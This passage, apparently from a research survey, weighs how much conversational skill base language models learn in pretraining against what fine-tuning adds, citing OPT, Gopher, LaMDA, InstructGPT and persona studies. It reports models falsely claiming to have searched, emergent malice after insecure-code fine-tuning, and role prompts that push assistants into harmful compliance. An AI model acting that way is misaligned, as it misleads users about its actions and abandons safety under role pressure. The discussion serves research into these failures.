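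OPT scored lower than BlenderBot on word overlap on every dataset except ConvAI2. But OPT always took the most probable next token and stopped after at most 32 tokens, while BlenderBot used the settings its developers had chosen. Some of the difference may therefore come from these settings rather than from what the models had learned.

OPT scored so well on ConvAI2 that Zhang, Roller and colleagues suspected the test conversations had leaked into its pretraining text. They searched that text for only one conversation, the first in the dataset, and did not find it. They also ran two better checks. On ConvAI2's hidden test set, which its organisers have never released, OPT had a perplexity of 10.7 and a word overlap of 0.185, practically the same as before. On Multi-Session Chat, a similar dataset that appeared after the web crawl used for pretraining, its perplexity was 9.7.

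These checks make it very unlikely that OPT had memorised the answers. Its pretraining text may still have included some of the public PersonaChat training conversations, which would have taught the model their style. The text certainly included other dialogue, in Reddit threads from the same source as BlenderBot's. OPT was also about 65 times BlenderBot's size. The comparison shows that a very large general model can predict small talk almost as well as a small model specialised for dialogue. It didn't test what fine-tuning would do for a model as large as OPT.

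The perplexity test also always gives the model a conversation history written by people, so the model never has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. Zhang, Roller and colleagues conclude that OPT is good at keeping a consistent persona, but neither perplexity nor word overlap measures consistency directly.

They also noticed that OPT handled direct instructions and blunt questions badly, and that it often repeated itself and got stuck in loops. Given an instruction, it tended to write a dialogue that opened with that instruction instead of carrying it out. A request to summarise an article might therefore produce a conversation between two people about the request. This makes OPT a poor assistant, but it hardly suggests that the model knows too little about dialogue. Zhang, Roller and colleagues suggested instruction tuning as a remedy, and recommended fine-tuning on curated dialogue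 for a separate reason, safety.

### Storing a prompt in the weights

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested how much prompt a model needs, using models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. Their main prompt contained 14 invented conversations, totaling about 4,600 words, between a person and an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much care or tuning.

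Askell and colleagues had contractors chat with two models at once and choose the more helpful and honest reply. They compared the full prompt with one cut to a single conversation, because models with no prompt would probably not have kept to the dialogue format or stopped in the right place. When both models had 52 billion parameters, contractors preferred the one with the short prompt 47 percent of the time. At 13 billion parameters, they preferred it 44 percent of the time. The thirteen extra conversations made only a modest improvement, which fits the idea that a prompt mostly identifies the kind of text and teaches the model little.

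Model size mattered much more. When both models had the full prompt, contractors preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to a 200-million-parameter one 84 percent of the time. On programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest.

A long prompt takes up part of the limited text that a model can process at once, and the computer has to process it in every conversation. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt would avoid this, but Askell and colleagues point out that it has a different effect from prompting. It trains the model to predict more text like the prompt, rather than whatever would come after it. For example, a model with the list of numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list becomes very good at counting, but it doesn't predict that its next text will begin with 64.

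Their alternative, context distillation, trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. For each possible next token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the original model's probabilities.

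For example, suppose the prompted model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 as the first word of a reply, while the unprompted one gives it 0.1. If we treat all other words as a single option, the divergence is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.97 bits

Training reduces this towards zero, which it reaches when the two models agree.

Askell and colleagues put the prompt in front of many passages, half from general pretraining text and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model on these passages, saved the probabilities of its 50 most likely next tokens at each position, and combined the rest into a single probability. Then they trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt.

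Contractors slightly preferred the prompted models, choosing the distilled versions 46 percent of the time at both 13 and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence of a loss. Training the largest model only on its own prompted predictions could therefore reproduce most of the prompt's effect, with no new examples of good conversation. Even if the base model could already do the job, a developer may have good reason to train a chatbot because training is cheaper than sending 4,600 words with every message.

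Askell and colleagues did not think prompting would be enough for a trustworthy assistant. They worried that a prompted model would imitate an honest person without being accurate about itself, for instance by implying that it could book a flight. Gopher's false claims of looking things up are an example of the same problem.

### What new conversations added

In 2022, Meta and DeepMind both trained large models on new data from people talking to chatbots, which the Gopher study had not done. Meta's is the closer comparison because it used OPT-175B again. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a version of that model fine-tuned on a large set of dialogue and question-answering datasets. Paid workers chose a task, asked a model with internet search to help with it over several turns, and marked each reply as good or not.

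With instructions alone, OPT-175B gave good replies 31.0 percent of the time. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised this to 43.0 percent, and fine-tuning raised it to 64.8 percent. Examples closed just over a third of the gap between instructions alone and fine-tuning.

The test favoured the fine-tuned model in two ways. Its training data included conversations collected with the same kind of task, and the prompted models had to follow a series of steps that Meta had designed for BlenderBot 3, such as writing a search query and extracting a fact. But SeeKeR, a much smaller dialogue model with three billion parameters, scored 49.3 percent before any training on feedback from these tasks, so familiarity with them is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. Some of it may come from practice at using search results rather than at conversation. However, workers' complaints about the reply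 itself also fell, from 15.4 percent of turns when the model was prompted with worked examples to 8.2 percent after fine-tuning.

DeepMind's follow-up to Gopher supports the same conclusion. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model, and gave it a prompt like Gopher's. The prompted model often broke their rules for helpfulness, such as staying on topic and not repeating itself. They then asked people to choose the best of several replies at each turn and used the choices for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the resulting system, Sparrow, to the prompted versions.

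On one measure, the prompted model outscored a model fine-tuned on the preferred replies. When the choice to search was left to the prompted model, raters judged 70 percent of its answers with evidence to be plausible and supported, compared with 57 percent for the fine-tuned model. Sparrow's best version reached 78 percent.

These results are compatible with the tie between the two Gophers. Gopher had already learned to predict what people say in web interviews. Raters' choices provide information that a web crawl rarely records, which is which of a chatbot's possible replies people want. The 2022 studies are good evidence that a prompt left room for improvement, but they changed the models' helpfulness, use of evidence and conversational skill together, so they can't show that the models had lacked conversational skill in particular.

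### Newer base models and their formats

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the right prompt depends on the base model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 maths questions and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when a template introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant, much as Gopher had. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template.

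Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent on five maths benchmarks when it received only the question, 23.8 percent with four worked examples, and 0.0 percent with the conversational user-and-assistant template. The weights were the same each time, so the zero was not due to an inability to do the maths.

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also reports that the choice of template significantly changed the scores of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a small Qwen3 base model produced "token-level gibberish" when prompted with a chat template's special markers, so the experimenters switched to plain text. These tests mostly use single questions. They show how sensitive a base model can be to the format of its prompt, but not how well it keeps up a conversation.

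One way to deal with this is to test every model in several formats. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) had base and aligned models fill in a decision after a dialogue. It tested both kinds of model with plain text and with the chat template, and also tried 14 other versions of the prompt.

Recent base models also make it harder to tell what a model learns from general text. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included questions joined to their answers, because its developers had used data from chat models in pretraining. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that nobody can rule out training on other models' output for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. If such a model chats well from a prompt, it may have learned to do so from an assistant's replies. Gopher is a better test because DeepMind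 trained it in November and December 2020, before the web held much text from chat assistants.

Some newer studies do place base models in real conversations. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) had eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions take over one speaker's part from the sixth turn of 707 everyday conversations, with the earlier human turns as the prompt. However, the study compares sentence structure and does not measure how good the replies were.

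Kang and colleagues prompted base models to write a person's next turn given only the dialogue so far. The results matched human turns better than those from instruction-tuned versions of the same models. This supports the claim that pretraining teaches models how people talk, though imitating a user is a different task from helping one. The base models also sometimes went off topic, and in long conversations they could lose track of the simulated person's goals.

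## The case that training is needed for conduct, not conversation

Gopher's claim to have looked something up was false, but it was otherwise a good conversational turn. Failures like this support the third view, that a large base model can converse without further training but needs it to be reliably truthful, safe and useful, and to stay in one role.

In a clear example from *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a pretrained model played Mount Everest and a user asked how tall it was. The model boasted of being the highest peak on Earth but gave no figure, adding, "You are probably not worthy of such information yet." The reply is relevant and in character, but it is rude and unhelpful. After fine-tuning, the model gave its height as over 29,000 feet.

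### How Google trained LaMDA

The largest version of LaMDA has 137 billion parameters. Half of its pretraining data was forum dialogue, so LaMDA can't show what a model learns from general text alone. Each reply from the pretrained model was the best of 16 sampled candidates, ranked by a combination of log probability and length.

Crowdworkers then held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each 14 to 30 turns long, and five other workers judged every reply. Like Meena's raters, they judged whether it made sense and, if so, whether it was specific. "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is a specific reply to "I love Eurovision", whereas "Me too" could be a reply to almost anything. If a reply was specific, they also judged whether it was interesting, for instance because it was witty or unexpected. A reply counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of the five workers judged it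 so.

The safety labels came from another 8,000 conversations. Workers chatted naturally, raised sensitive topics or tried to provoke bad replies. Three raters then checked each reply against a list of safety objectives.

LaMDA learned from these labels to grade replies as well as write them. Each grading example contains a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality and a rating, such as "SENSIBLE 1". The loss covers only the rating. To grade a new reply, the software appends "SENSIBLE" and checks the probability the model assigns to a 1. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply.

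When a user sends a message, LaMDA writes several candidate replies. The software discards any with a predicted safety below a threshold, then ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose the three probabilities for a dull reply are 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1, those for a good reply are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and those for a witty remark that may not make sense are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Their scores are 3.25, 3.8 and 3.5, so the good reply ranks first. With equal weights, the witty remark would have ranked first.

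Google also used the grader to choose training data. The grader scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining text, and Google fine-tuned LaMDA to write replies like the 800,000 that passed.

The last stage taught LaMDA to check facts. In 4,000 conversations, workers looked for claims that needed a source, wrote search queries and corrected the replies. LaMDA learned to begin each output with a label that sends it either to the user or to a toolset containing a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its first draft claimed that she had inspired Miró, though his career was ending when she held her first solo exhibitions. Two searches found no support for the claim. The final reply instead mentioned her training in Japanese flower arrangement and included a link.

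### Which of LaMDA's gains were conversational?

Workers rated the quality of replies to 1,477 short conversations and the safety of replies to 1,458 provocative turns. They also checked facts in replies to 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia. Of the replies that make factual claims, groundedness is the share that a known source supports. Informativeness is the share of all replies that make supported factual claims. All scores are percentages.

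| Measure | Pretrained, 2B | Pretrained, 8B | Pretrained, 137B | Fine-tuned, 2B | Fine-tuned, 8B | Fine-tuned, 137B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 76.6 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 88.0 | 92.3 |
| Specificity | 46.5 | 46.5 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Interestingness | 10.8 | 11.3 | 15.8 | 23.4 | 22.2 | 25.7 |
| Safety | 84.8 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| Groundedness | 45.0 | 47.1 | 57.9 | 53.0 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
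| Informativeness | 29.2 | 29.5 | 41.3 | 41.8 | 50.2 | 62.3 |

Thoppilan and colleagues conclude that scale alone improves quality but does little for safety. Going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters added almost as much to safety (3.2 points) as to sensibleness (3.6), so the contrast is less sharp than they suggest. But nearly all the safety gain came between 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the half-point gain after that could easily be chance.

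Fine-tuning mattered much more than size. The smallest fine-tuned model was safer, far more specific and slightly more sensible than the largest pretrained one. The large pretrained model did better only on groundedness, probably because it had memorised more facts.

The largest gain from fine-tuning, in specificity, is a problem for the third view because it concerns how well a reply fits the conversation. At 137 billion parameters, specificity rose by 29.2 points and sensibleness, which also concerns fit, rose by 12.1, compared with 7.2 for safety. The pretrained model's sensibleness score of 80.2 percent also left a lot of room for improvement. If each reply failed independently, the pretrained model would produce ten sensible replies in a row only 11 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent at the fine-tuned score of 92.3 percent.

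Supporters of the third view can answer that people rated replies for this stage but didn't write better ones for LaMDA to copy. The 800,000 turns came from LaMDA's pretraining data, and the grader chose among replies that LaMDA had generated. The pretrained model's software also chose among candidates, but its rule favoured probable replies, which tend to be bland. Much of the gain in specificity may therefore come from better selection. However, Thoppilan and colleagues tested the new ranking and the extra training together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

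The gain in groundedness has less to do with conversation, though search explains only part of it, since groundedness had already reached 67.9 percent before LaMDA learned to use its tools. The share of replies that made any factual claim (informativeness divided by groundedness) also rose, from about 71 percent in the pretrained model to 74 percent at that stage and 85 percent in the finished model, so LaMDA did not become more grounded by avoiding such claims.

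The best evidence for the third view comes from a smaller test with assigned roles. The pretrained and fine-tuned models each played Mount Everest after a single greeting in that role, and a music recommender after a few example turns. Workers judged 85 percent of the pretrained model's Everest replies consistent with the role, but only 18 percent helpful. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 91 and 65 percent. For the music recommender, it raised consistency from 84 to 89 percent and helpfulness from 31 to 57 percent. The test covered only 600 turns across the four versions, so the differences in consistency could be chance, but the differences in helpfulness are too large for that. Part of the improvement in helpfulness came from search, because a helpful reply had to contain correct information.

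### Safety and knowledge in Meta's models

OPT-175B shows that a model's conduct can lag far behind its conversational ability. It predicted small talk almost as well as BlenderBot 1, but it did worse when Zhang, Roller and colleagues tested the safety of both models' replies. On harmless messages, 3.3 percent of OPT's replies were unsafe, compared with 2.8 percent of BlenderBot's. On the "Unsafe" set, which contains unsafe messages not designed to trick a model, the figures were 56.7 percent and 25.0 percent.

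The same test complicates the distinction between conduct and conversation. The Reddit model that Meta used to build BlenderBot 1 gave unsafe replies to 45.0 percent of the "Unsafe" messages. After Meta fine-tuned it on conversations chosen for personality, knowledge and empathy, not for safety, its unsafe replies fell by almost half. The workers who wrote those conversations were probably much more polite than Reddit users, so the model learned better conduct as it learned to talk like them.

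When Meta later fine-tuned OPT, about half of the improvement over the prompted model was in handling information rather than in conversation. *BlenderBot 3* reports that workers complained about the use of search results in 18.5 percent of turns when the model was prompted with worked examples, and in 11.6 percent after fine-tuning. Complaints about the reply itself fell by only slightly more.

A comparison with BlenderBot 1 in casual conversation supports the same conclusion. *BlenderBot 3* reports that workers found 46.4 percent of the new model's turns knowledgeable, up from 14.7 percent for its much smaller predecessor. However, they rated slightly fewer of its turns consistent (85.8 percent against 87.0) and fewer engaging (88.1 against 93.9). A far larger model, more training data and access to search made the chatbot more knowledgeable, but not more consistent or engaging.

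### From dialogue data to instructions and preferences

OpenAI's InstructGPT showed that developers could improve a model's conduct without building a dialogue dataset. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 on requests written by its customers and contractors. In the data used for ranking answers, only 8.4 percent of the requests were chat, while 45.6 percent asked for a piece of writing, such as a story.

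After GPT-3 had learned to imitate answers written by the contractors, they ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r that would reproduce these rankings. For a request x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, its loss was

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The function σ turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer. No difference gives 50 percent, and a difference of 2 in the first answer's favor gives 88 percent. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the main model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that had imitated the contractors.

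Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information in 21 percent of cases and GPT-3 in 41 percent.

Under this method, people rank chat replies just as they rank summaries, so conversation becomes one kind of request among many. That didn't noticeably harm InstructGPT's replies to conversational questions. *BlenderBot 3* compares its model with InstructGPT on questions about current events. Judges found BlenderBot 3 more up to date 82 percent of the time, since it could search the web, but they found InstructGPT more sensible 57 percent of the time and the two equally interesting. The test used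 single replies, so it doesn't show which model would have done better in a longer exchange.

### The assistant as a trained default

By 2026, researchers were describing an assistant's conduct as that of a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a base model with a suitable prompt is already a rudimentary assistant.

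Marks and colleagues support the idea with an odd result of fine-tuning. A model trained to write insecure code in answer to simple requests may start expressing a wish to harm people, although no such wish appears in the training data. This wider change does not appear if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that unrequested sabotage is evidence of a malicious character, while writing bad code on request is not. They are unsure how fully their account explains an assistant's behaviour.

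*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related effect from non-dialogue text. Assistants fine-tuned on third-person stories about people took on traits of the characters they resembled. Training for conduct may therefore need neither conversations nor instructions.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer 240 questions, both normally and while playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while answering, and averaged them for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average activations across the played roles to the average activations when the model answers normally.

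Lu and colleagues then pushed the activations of two base models along this axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards helpful professions, such as therapist and consultant, and away from religious callings. This suggests that the Assistant developed from helpful human characters the models had learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also supports this conclusion, because directions for character traits extracted early in pretraining still changed those traits in the finished assistant. Neither result shows that the base models would have behaved well by default, and their pretraining text may have included chatbot transcripts.

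Some developers want to settle the assistant's conduct even earlier, during pretraining. The method in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) inserts moral reflections in the future assistant's voice throughout the pretraining documents, then uses post-training to attach the assistant to that character. If this works well, much of the training for conduct would happen before any training on conversations with users.

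### How well the role holds

Post-training makes the assistant role a default, but models can drift from it. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code and writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted much of a model's position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but little of its change since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). The drift therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on a gradual loss of the role.

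This kind of drift can affect safety. When Lu and colleagues gave one of the models a role and then asked it a harmful question, the model complied more often the further the role had moved it from the Assistant. The correlation was moderate, and the particular role also mattered, since playing a demon led to more harmful answers than playing an angel, though both moved the model about equally far.

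They reduced the problem without retraining by setting a minimum for the activations' position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is h's position along that axis, and τ is the minimum. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 units of v. When the position is above the minimum, the formula changes nothing. Applying it at several layers cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that assign a harmful role, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

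Models can also drift towards the Assistant when a developer has given them another role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. One possible cause, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the original instruction has less influence as the conversation grows. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) finds that agents can also revert to the default identity when their role is removed from the system message, even if it remains in the conversation.

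In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a real coding session with 1,242 user turns. At 12 points they copied the session and asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that would normally disclaim any preference might now choose Python. On a four-point scale of assistant-like style, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after coding turns than after meaningless filler of the same length. The drop appeared early and did not grow steadily.

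This doesn't contradict the stability that Lu and colleagues saw in coding, because they measured activations during the coding itself. It is also weaker evidence of a failing role than it first appears, because all 23 models read a transcript that Claude had written, and most of them may have been imitating another model's style. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions, the judging models disagreed even about the direction of the average effect. Direct questions about identity produced little change. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted most, Claude Fable 5.1 drifted less, and GPT-6 hardly drifted at all.

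### Prompts also shape conduct

If a prompt can select a character, it should be able to select one who behaves well. In the InstructGPT study, two of the researchers competed for an hour to write the best example-based prompt for GPT-3. With the winning prompt, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71 percent of the time instead of 85 percent. In log-odds, the units of the reward model's formula, a single prompt cut InstructGPT's lead by about half, from 1.73 to 0.90.

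Meta's safety tests also support this reply. *BlenderBot 3* ran the "Unsafe" set again and found that OPT-175B gave unsafe replies 38.9 percent of the time with written instructions and 28.3 percent with worked examples, compared with 56.7 percent in the earlier run with only speaker labels. BlenderBot 1 scored about the same in both runs, so the figures are roughly comparable. Fine-tuning OPT lowered the rate to 21.7 percent, only modestly better than worked examples did. Yet on messages designed to provoke bad replies, worked examples raised OPT's rate from 22.2 to 30.0 percent. The examples were meant to demonstrate tasks such as searching, and a prompt written for safety might have done better.

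Even a short reminder can help a trained assistant return to its expected style. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens after the coding session, and nearly all the models recovered. But the reminder included the claim that they had no aesthetic preferences, and some test questions were about preferences, so it partly supplied the answers.

A developer who relies on a prompt for good conduct also has to worry about what users will add to it. Lu and colleagues prompted three trained assistants to play a role likely to comply with harmful requests, and the assistants gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time. Without the role, the rate was 0.5 to 4.5 percent. Post-training had given these models a much safer default than OPT's, but a prompt could still override it.

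## How much conversation general training text contains

The base models in these arguments all had conversation in their pretraining data. "General text" only meant text that developers hadn't chosen purely for its dialogue, and the amount of dialogue in it varied enormously. This is partly why the three views differ. Two people can agree on the facts about Gopher, yet one may credit its conversational ability to general pretraining and the other to the interviews in its pretraining data.

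### The training text of LaMDA, OPT and Gopher

LaMDA's training data had by far the most conversation. Thoppilan and colleagues count 1.12 billion dialogues in it, with 13.39 billion utterances, or about 12 per dialogue. Dialogue from public forums makes up 50 percent of the data. English Wikipedia, programming sites and C4 (a filtered crawl of the web) supply 12.5 percent each, and the rest is other web pages, half of them in English.

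The whole collection has 1.56 trillion words. If the shares refer to words, about 780 billion of them are forum dialogue, more than 400 times the size of DialoGPT's training set. The largest LaMDA model trained on only a little over a quarter of the collection, since its three million training steps of 256,000 tokens add up to about 770 billion tokens. If half of those tokens were forum dialogue, that half alone would still exceed all the text Gopher trained on.

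The conversation in OPT's training data came mainly from Reddit. Reddit discussions branch, so Zhang, Roller and colleagues kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which shrank the Reddit data by about 66 percent. In these chains, each comment replies to the one before it, as a chatbot must. The training data also includes film and television subtitles and discussions from the technology forum Hacker News.

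Neither the description of OPT's 180-billion-token corpus nor its datasheet gives Reddit's share. Zhang, Roller and colleagues call the presence of unmoderated social media discussions in the corpus "significant", and suggest that it helped OPT recognise hate speech. They label OPT "unsupervised" in their dialogue tests because it had no training on dialogue datasets, although it had trained on these discussions.

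Gopher is the closest of the three to a general model. Its pretraining text was 48 percent MassiveWeb (DeepMind's own collection of web pages), 27 percent books, 10 percent news and 10 percent C4, with a little computer code and Wikipedia. None of these is a dialogue collection, but Rae and colleagues filtered MassiveWeb for interviews, which allows a rough estimate of how much conversation it held. They fine-tuned on about 5 billion tokens of the filtered text. If that was all the filter found, it selected 1 percent of MassiveWeb. Pretraining used about 144 billion tokens from MassiveWeb, so it would have included about 1.4 billion tokens of labelled two-person dialogue. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because the fine-tuning may have used only part of the filtered set or gone through it more than once.

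The filter also missed most other kinds of conversation. For example, it rejected any exchange with a third speaker, and it didn't cover the books. Gopher trained on about 81 billion tokens from books. If a twentieth of those were dialogue between characters, that would be about 4 billion tokens, nearly three times the estimate for labelled dialogue.

These totals count a forum thread, an interview and a scene in a novel as equivalent, which they probably aren't. *Interview* (Majumder, Li and colleagues, 2020) collected 105,000 conversations from transcripts of news interviews. Language models trained on them did better on other collections of spoken dialogue than models trained on the large datasets then available, which mostly substituted written text for speech. Gopher's interviews may therefore have taught it more about spoken conversation than the same amount of Reddit would have. Gopher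 also predicted books better than the best earlier models but did worse on Ubuntu IRC, a set of chat-room logs. This may mean its training mixture lacked similar text, though Rae and colleagues suspect the cause is how their tokenizer handles numbers.

### Is LaMDA a dialogue model or a general one?

Thoppilan and colleagues say that LaMDA can serve as a general language model before fine-tuning, unlike Meena and BlenderBot, which were trained only on dialogue. Their claim is reasonable, since the half of LaMDA's training data that isn't forum dialogue is very large, and LaMDA can write simple programs and translate a story into German.

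"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" says the pretraining mixture was chosen to make the model perform well on dialogue while keeping its other abilities. Some of the non-forum half is conversational too, because some of the programming sites are question-and-answer sites. The pretrained LaMDA therefore belongs with the dialogue models as evidence about the effects of training data.

Before fine-tuning, only about half of the largest LaMDA model's replies were specific to the conversation, even though it had been trained on a lot of forum dialogue. This is evidence against the view that a base model mainly lacks exposure to conversation. Forum users often post replies that would fit almost anywhere, and a model that predicts those replies accurately will produce similar ones.

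### Chatbot text in newer base models

Recent base models may have learned from assistants' output, which is now common on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that is a major source of training text. They ran AI-text detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by using pages from before 2022, which should contain almost no AI text. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited.

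The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It ranged from 11.6 percent on the most widely linked sites to 27.5 percent on the least linked, so a developer who favours prominent sites will collect a smaller share.

Most of this text is probably articles and business pages rather than conversations. A model can learn an assistant's writing style from it without learning how an assistant takes turns. But collections of transcripts of people talking to chatbots, such as WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M, are also public. Kang and colleagues used both to test base models, with only the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" to mark the speakers. A base model trained on such collections would already have learned this format, and its training data might include the test conversations.

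One way to avoid this is to use an older model, such as OpenAI's davinci-002, which *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* treats as relatively "clean".

Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that chatbot text had not yet reshaped base models when Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the two they examined, were trained. The helpful characters they found in these models were human, and the association with being an AI seems to have come mostly from post-training. If chatbot transcripts had been the main source of the Assistant character, we would expect the base models to describe an AI more readily. But both models date from 2024, and the web has changed a lot since then.

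### Instruction data in newer base models

Developers also deliberately add examples of requests and answers to pretraining, usually near the end. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. They continued pretraining two copies of a partly trained model for 50,000 steps, one on natural text alone and the other on the same mixture with 7 percent instruction data.

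| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 61.61 | 78.86 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

Some of these gains may come from learning the format of test questions and how to answer them. None of the tests measures conversation. The drop on HellaSwag may not mean much, because in the final pair of models Bilibili released, the one trained with instruction data scored 18 points higher on the same test.

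Comparisons of base models with assistants can mislead if a model called "base" has been trained on instruction data. For example, Bilibili released the version pretrained with such data as Index-1.9B-Base. It is a base model in the usual sense, but its training already included examples of answering requests. Li and colleagues note that readers can rarely tell from public reports whether pretraining included instruction data.

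It is not unusual for pretraining data to include instruction data. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of models, reports using instructions, questions with answers, and worked reasoning in a late stage of pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that models need significantly less instruction tuning later when instruction data makes up as little as 1 percent of the training samples at this stage.

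If Gopher had answered a bare question, that would have suggested that ordinary text had taught it to respond to people, but a base model from 2026 may answer only because its developers included instruction data in pretraining. Results from newer base models are therefore weak support for the view that a prompt is enough, unless the developers disclose what was in the training data.

### Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931

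*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. Its 260 billion tokens come from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. This text must contain plenty of conversation, in novels for instance, but it includes no internet forums or chatbot transcripts.

Levine and colleagues wanted to turn this base model into a conversation partner without using modern chat data, which would have taught it modern facts and manners. They started with old reference works whose regular structure makes them easy to convert into requests and answers. These included etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of fables. For example, a manual's sample letter declining an invitation can become the answer to a request for such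 a letter. They fine-tuned talkie on these pairs in a simple chat format.

The next stage was preference training. Levine and colleagues generated new prompts for summarising documents, answering questions and continuing conversations. They then trained talkie towards the responses that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern assistant, judged better. On prompts kept out of training, Claude Sonnet's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations it had with another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6, to improve its weak points in conversation.

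When talkie scored 2.0, it had already finished training on the etiquette manuals. The whole improvement came afterward, while Claude was choosing between its answers. Claude also produced the scores, so talkie may partly have learned to give answers that Claude rates highly. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback inevitably pulls talkie away from its period. After this training, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles, the numbered lists typical of modern websites.

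Talkie is good evidence that a model can learn to chat without seeing web forums or chatbot transcripts in pretraining. It is much weaker evidence about what the old text taught it, because the rating after the purely historical stage was low and there is no rating for the base model with a good prompt. Talkie also has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so the filter for modern text must have missed a few later documents, though probably not enough to teach it to converse.

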